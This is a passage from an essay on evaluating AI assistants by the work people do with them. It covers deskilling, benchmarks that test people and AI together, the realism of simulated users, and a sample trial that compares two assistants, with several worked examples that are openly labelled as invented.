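Few people worry that calculators have made them slower at long division, and Van de Sande and colleagues make a similar argument about the Polish doctors. If an AI reliably spots growths, doctors can spend less effort watching every frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. The researchers call this skill reallocation, and say it becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is missing or misleading.

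One reply is that tools break down. In UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, the gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique warns that patients may lose the benefit of a top doctor's skill when technical problems make the AI unavailable. Outages don't always reveal a loss of skill, though. Yao cites a call-centre study in which workers who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than before they got it. Ordinary experience on the job could explain some of that gain.

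Yao also replies that AI still makes mistakes on tasks beyond its abilities, and people need expertise to catch them. Shen and Tamkin's result on debugging is relevant here because developers need to debug when an assistant writes faulty code.

Losing the skill to check the AI's work may cause more errors than losing the skill to work without it, as an invented example shows. Suppose a team handles 1,000 cases, and the AI is unavailable for 20 of them. If the team's unaided accuracy has fallen from 70% to 60%, those 20 cases will include two extra errors. The AI handles the other 980 and gets 98 wrong. If the team used to catch half of these mistakes and now catches 30%, about 20 more errors will get through, ten times as many as the outages add.

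This reply depends on the AI's error rate. If the AI got only five of the 980 cases wrong, the same decline in checking would let through just one more error. The reply also assumes that people need to be able to do a task to check it, which isn't always true. Someone who can't write a proof may still be able to run software that checks one. Researchers can test the assumption by planting errors in AI output and seeing whether people who have lost unaided skill catch fewer of them.

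So the objection is persuasive for skills whose only use is to produce work that a machine can reliably produce and check. It is much weaker for diagnosis, or for any job where a rare failure could kill someone. It is weaker still for novices, because a profession that stops training them will eventually run out of people who can check the AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule regular practice without AI and separately track how doctors perform with and without it.

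### How a short trial can pick the wrong assistant

Suppose a company is choosing between two assistants. Assistant A gives complete answers and adds 25 points to whatever its users could score alone. Assistant B gives hints and adds 15. Everyone starts with an unaided score of 60. Each month, A's users lose half a point from their unaided score because they get less practice, B's users gain one point, and people with no assistant gain half a point.

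| | Unaided, start | Joint score, start | Unaided, after a year | Joint score, after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 60 | 85 | 54 | 79 |
| Assistant B | 60 | 75 | 72 | 87 |
| No assistant | 60 | – | 66 | – |

A one-day trial would favour A by ten points. B overtakes A during the seventh month and leads by eight points at the end of the year. A's benefit also shrinks from 25 points to 13, because its users are now compared with people who have reached 66 by themselves.

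The better choice depends on how long people will stay. Averaged over the whole year, A's users still produce slightly better work, at 82 compared with 81. A company that hires people for six months should prefer A, while one that trains people for a career should prefer B. The workers may prefer B in either case, since they keep their unaided ability when they change jobs.

Adding an unaided test to a short trial may not reveal the problem. After a month, A's users would score 59.5 alone and B's users 61. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 12, a trial would need about 1,000 people per group to detect that difference reliably. After a year, the difference would be 18 points, which a small trial could detect.

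The monthly changes in this example are made up, and real ones might slow down or stop. Measuring them takes a long trial, and few people would agree to go without AI for a year. A company that has already decided to buy an assistant can instead randomly assign each employee to A or B and test everyone without AI every few months.

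## Evaluating an assistant by the work people do with it

Developers can raise a model's score on tests of the AI alone without making the model easier to work with. In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (2025), Haupt and Brynjolfsson argue that researchers should run more "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI solve tasks together. Benchmarks influence what developers work on, so they expect joint tests to lead developers to build assistants that help people instead of replacing them. Joint tests can also show whether an explanation helps the person reading it.

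Safety researchers already test what people can do with a model's help when they check whether it could help someone design a biological weapon. Kulveit and colleagues point out that testing the model alone would greatly underestimate this danger. By the same reasoning, testing an assistant alone would underestimate its benefits.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, the web page for Haupt and Brynjolfsson's project, recommends reporting how much the result improves with each extra minute of a person's time. In this invented example, the better assistant depends on how busy people are:

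| Human time per task | Joint score with A | Joint score with B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 70 | 76 |
| 20 minutes | 82 | 79 |

### Cost, variation and changing models

Joint tests cost more than automatic ones, and how much more depends on the task. Chang and colleagues paid each of the 650 people in ChatBench's main study $5 plus small bonuses, so basic pay came to about $3,250 in total. A study that needed 650 lawyers for an afternoon would cost far more.

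People also differ in skill and motivation, so two laboratories that recruit different people can get different scores for the same assistant, even if both assign participants at random. A joint score therefore describes an assistant used by a certain kind of person, and researchers should say what kind when they publish it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using this variation to test how well an assistant adapts to different people.

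Models that change before a study ends are harder to deal with. One team considered using Claude 3.5 Sonnet in an experiment, but Anthropic retired the model in October 2025. A six-month trial can't help anyone choose between this month's models, but it can still answer questions that stay relevant for longer, such as whether an assistant should write full drafts or only comment on them.

Kulveit and colleagues propose three levels of testing. Developers would screen models with cheap tests of the AI alone, refine them with simulated users, and save tests with real people for systems close to release. This seems sensible, but the middle level works only if simulated users behave enough like real ones.

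### Four existing benchmarks

ChatBench used multiple-choice questions, but three other benchmarks use longer tasks.

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) had people and AI agents plan trips, analyse data and write the related-work section of a research paper. *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gave programmers tasks that AI models had failed. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether the models that do a job best are also the best at helping someone else do it.

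| Benchmark | Who worked with the AI | What stayed the same | Size | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBench | Online workers | Questions | 396 questions, 7,336 conversations | A 25-point gap between two models shrank to 5–9 points |
| Collaborative Gym | People, or a simulated user | Starting request | 99 people, 150 sessions | Users preferred the joint result in 66–86% of cases |
| CentaurEval | Computer science students and recent graduates | Task templates and coding tool | 45 people, 180 attempts | 31% passed with AI, 19% without |
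| CentaurBench | A weaker language model | The weaker model | 7 tasks, 10 runs | The best model alone was not the best helper on 5 tasks |

In Collaborative Gym, users compared the joint result with one an AI agent had produced alone from the same request. They preferred the joint result for 86% of travel plans, 74% of data analyses and 66% of research summaries. They may have favoured work they had helped to make, and a reader who didn't know which result was which might have chosen differently. Nobody did the tasks without AI, so the study can't show augmentation or synergy.

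The study's results with simulated users show why an evaluation should include unfinished work. GPT-4o finished 87.3% of travel plans alone and 73.5% with a simulated user. The finished plans scored an average of 0.59 out of 1 when it worked alone and 0.67 with the user. If unfinished plans score zero, the averages become 0.52 and 0.49, and the apparent benefit of working together disappears.

In CentaurBench, one model writes advice, a weaker model uses it to do the task, and a panel of language models compares the results without knowing which model advised. On three of the seven tasks, the weaker model did better without advice than with advice from any of the advisers, and only one adviser improved its work on average. These results may not apply to people, because the benchmark has no human participants and a person can ignore bad advice or ask what it means. But they are consistent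 with CollabSkill's finding that agents can rank differently when they work alone and when they work with people.

### Do real jobs need both partners?

CentaurEval's tasks combine repetitive work that takes people a long time with things AI models handled badly, such as vague requirements, diagrams and poorly documented old code. Each of the 45 participants did two tasks alone and two with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, and had an hour for each.

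| | Passed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.7% | 0.2% to 1.9% |
| People alone | 18.9% | 12.1% to 28.2% |
| People with AI | 31.1% | 22.5% to 41.3% |

Synergy was about +12 points, whereas the meta-analyses found negative synergy on average. However, Luo and colleagues had chosen tasks that the AI would almost always fail. They kept a template only if their baseline model solved at most one of 20 versions and each of the other models they checked solved at most one of 10. The AI's own score was therefore bound to be close to zero, so any benefit people got from using it would count as synergy.

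The tasks did not strictly need both partners either, since people working alone passed 11 of 30 attempts at the easy tasks, compared with 13 of 30 with AI. The AI helped more on the hard tasks, where passes rose from 2 of 30 to 7 of 30.

The study shows that people and AI can together solve some tasks that neither usually solves alone, but it doesn't show how common such tasks are. Suppose they make up 10% of a company's work and have a synergy of +12, while the other 90% has a synergy of −5. The average synergy is then −3.3, so a company that tested only the first kind of task would be wrong to conclude that it should put a person on every job.

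To find out how much real work needs both a person and an AI, researchers would have to draw tasks at random from what people do in their jobs, and repeat the test as models improve. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that whether a task needs a person depends on the model. They tested the models that Copilot offered in July 2025, so newer agents may now solve many of the tasks alone. They released 450 versions of the tasks, so anyone can check this.

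### Simulated users

A simulated user is a language model that plays the human's part in a conversation. It usually gets a description of the user's goal and some information that the assistant can learn only by asking. The two models then exchange messages until the simulated user ends the conversation or they reach a limit. Developers can run thousands of such conversations without recruiting anyone, and can test every new version of an assistant on the same tasks.

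Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, checked how realistic simulated users are. They had 451 people play the customers in a benchmark of 165 tasks, in which an AI agent serves airline and shop customers. They compared these people with 31 simulated users dealing with the same agent.

| Share of messages | People | GPT-4o as the customer |
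|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to give all their details at once and rarely complained when the agent made a mistake. This made the agent's job easier, and it completed up to 77.8% of the tasks with simulated customers, compared with 63.6% with people. The human participants were acting out written instructions, so real customers may differ even more from the simulated ones.

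The choice of model to play the user also affects the agent's measured success rate. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the agent the same and changed only the simulated user, and the agent's success rate ranged from 67% to 76%. A gap that large could easily be mistaken for a difference between two agents.

They also compared simulated users with people in four countries. On tasks where the agent succeeded 60% of the time with a simulated user, it succeeded 39% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it always failed with the simulated user, it succeeded 31% of the time with Americans. The second gap is partly an artefact, because the researchers sorted the tasks by those same simulated results, and a score of zero can only go up. That doesn't explain the first gap, but each of these figures comes from only three tasks.

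The simulation's average error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A developer who relied on it could miss that an agent serves some customers badly.

The problem extends beyond customer service to coding and writing. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulated users with real ones on these tasks and found a large gap in behavior. Combining pairs of simulated users with different habits was a first step towards closing it.

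Telling a model to act more like a person may not be enough. When Zhou and colleagues wrote instructions based on their findings, some habits became more realistic, but the overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

Training simulated users on real conversations looks more promising. In ChatBench, an untrained simulated user's accuracy with GPT-4o correlated at 0.41 with real people's accuracy across questions. GPT-4o's accuracy without a user correlated at 0.49, so adding the simulated user made the prediction worse. Training the simulated user on ChatBench conversations raised the correlation to 0.63 on new questions.

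In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained assistants with simulated users, then asked 283 people to compare the assistants. An assistant trained with an ordinary role-playing model won 51% of comparisons against the original assistant, no better than chance. One trained with a model that had learned from real users' messages won 58%. In a separate automatic test, the second assistant's advantage over the first was largest in creative writing, with no clear difference in mathematics or coding.

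These assistants were small, and the right training data may depend on the task. Four models trained to imitate users or human behaviour did not close the gap in Zhou and colleagues' customer-service test.

### Checking simulated users against people

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers each subject and includes easy and hard ones. Researchers should report whether the assistants rank in the same order with people as with simulated users. If they use some human conversations to improve the simulation, they should check it against others.

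The smaller set can also correct the simulated scores. Suppose a developer tests two assistants on 500 tasks with simulated users, and people repeat 50 of the tasks, chosen at random:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users, all 500 tasks | 80 | 76 |
| Simulated users, the 50 repeated tasks | 81 | 75 |
| People, the same 50 tasks | 62 | 66 |
| Correction | −19 | −9 |
| Corrected score for all tasks | 61 | 67 |

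A led by four points with simulated users, and B leads by six after the correction, but 50 tasks are too few to show that B is better. If the gap between the human and simulated results typically varies by 40 points from task to task, the 95% interval for B's lead runs from about −10 to 22. The check does show that the simulation overestimates A.

People would have to complete about 340 tasks to confirm a six-point lead, so the simulation would save little. Simulated users are therefore more useful for ruling out assistants that are much worse than the others than for choosing between two good ones.

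### What if people make the result worse?

Joint tests may matter less as AI improves. In the kidney trial, doctors using GPT-5 did much worse than GPT-5 alone. If a person only makes the result worse, it makes sense to let the AI work alone and test it that way.

An organisation still needs at least one joint test to find out whether this is true of its own work, but it may not need to repeat the test for every new model. There are also three reasons to think people will remain part of much of the work, though none applies everywhere.

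**People decide what the work is for.** Someone planning a holiday may not know they prefer a quiet hotel to a central one until they see both. A test of the AI alone starts from a finished request, so it leaves out how the person works out what they want. This is a strong reason to test people and AI together on writing, design and planning, but a weak one for counting cells in an image, where someone can state the aim once and use it for every case.

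**People know things the AI doesn't.** A developer may remember why a strange piece of code exists, and a nurse may notice that a patient looks worse than yesterday. An assistant can draw on this knowledge by asking good questions, but a test of the AI alone wouldn't measure that ability. People's advantage shrinks as organisations give AI systems access to more of their records. Researchers can measure what is left by giving the AI all the relevant files and seeing how much of the gap remains between its score alone and the score it achieves with a person.

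**Someone has to be responsible for the result.** A lawyer is responsible for a court filing, whoever drafted it, so the joint score describes what clients will receive. It doesn't show that the lawyer improves the filing. If people's changes tend to make the work worse, an organisation could have them check a random sample or approve the system as a whole, where the law allows it. Testing how well people catch the AI's mistakes would help the organisation decide.

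Tests of the AI alone may be enough when someone can write down the aim in full, the AI has all the relevant information and nobody has to approve each result. Much office work doesn't yet meet all three conditions. Even when work does meet them, the test should use requests that ordinary users wrote.

### A plan for comparing two assistants

Suppose a company has 300 analysts who write short reports recommending which supplier to use. Assistant A writes a complete report straight away. Assistant B first asks what the report is for, then shows the evidence behind each recommendation. The company could compare them as follows:

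1. **Choose the tasks.** It draws 40 jobs at random from last year's work, records which version of each assistant it is testing, and decides in advance that the joint score is the main result.
2. **Test the assistants alone.** Each assistant gets the files for all 40 jobs, with requests written by ordinary analysts.
3. **Assign the participants.** All 300 analysts write one report without AI. The company then randomly assigns 100 to A, 100 to B and 100 to no AI, making sure that the groups had similar scores on the first report. Groups of this size give about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations.
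4. **Score the work blind.** Everyone writes four reports over eight weeks. Two outside experts score one randomly chosen report from each person without knowing who used which assistant, and a third person checks its facts. Analysts don't know which report will count.
5. **Plant errors.** In a separate session, everyone with an assistant gets 20 prepared suggestions in its usual format, four of them seriously wrong. The company tells people beforehand that the trial includes deliberate errors, and keeps these suggestions out of real work.
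6. **Ask what people believe.** After each report, analysts estimate its score and what they would have scored without AI.
7. **Test people later without AI.** A month after the assistants are gone, everyone writes a report about an unfamiliar kind of purchase.

The results might look like this, with scores out of 100:

| | No AI | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant alone | – | 76 | 71 |
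| Score of analysts' reports | 65 | 72 | 79 |
| Minutes per report | 120 | 70 | 85 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | – | 55% | 30% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | – | 88% | 86% |
| Analysts' estimate of their score | 70 | 84 | 81 |
| Score without AI a month later | 67 | 62 | 67 |

Assistant A scores five points higher than assistant B when each works alone, but analysts' reports score seven points higher when they work with B. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 12, the 95% interval for that seven-point difference is about 4 to 10 points. Augmentation, the gain over analysts working alone, is +7 points for A and +14 for B. Synergy, the gain over either the analysts or the assistant alone, whichever scores higher, is −4 for A and +8 for B.

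One possible reason, based on the planted errors, is that analysts accepted many more wrong suggestions from A than from B, though they accepted sound ones about equally often from both. The trial doesn't show whether B's questions, its evidence or something else caused this difference. A's users also thought more highly of their own reports than B's users did of theirs, so the company might have picked the wrong assistant if it had relied on a satisfaction survey. A's users did worse without AI a month later, which matters if the company wants analysts who can check the AI's work.

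Each report takes 15 minutes longer with B, so the company has to decide whether seven points are worth the extra time. It also has to consider using A without the analysts. The analysts' reports with B scored three points higher than the reports A produced alone, but the interval runs from about −1 to 7, so A alone might be just as good. It would also save 85 minutes per report. If someone must read and approve every recommendation anyway, much of that saving disappears, and B is the better choice.

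The suppliers will probably release new versions within months. The company can then repeat the test of the assistants alone and run the planted-error session again with a few dozen analysts. If B still asks questions and shows its evidence, and analysts still reject most of its wrong suggestions, the original result is probably still a reasonable guide. If the new version instead writes complete reports straight away, the company should run the full trial again.
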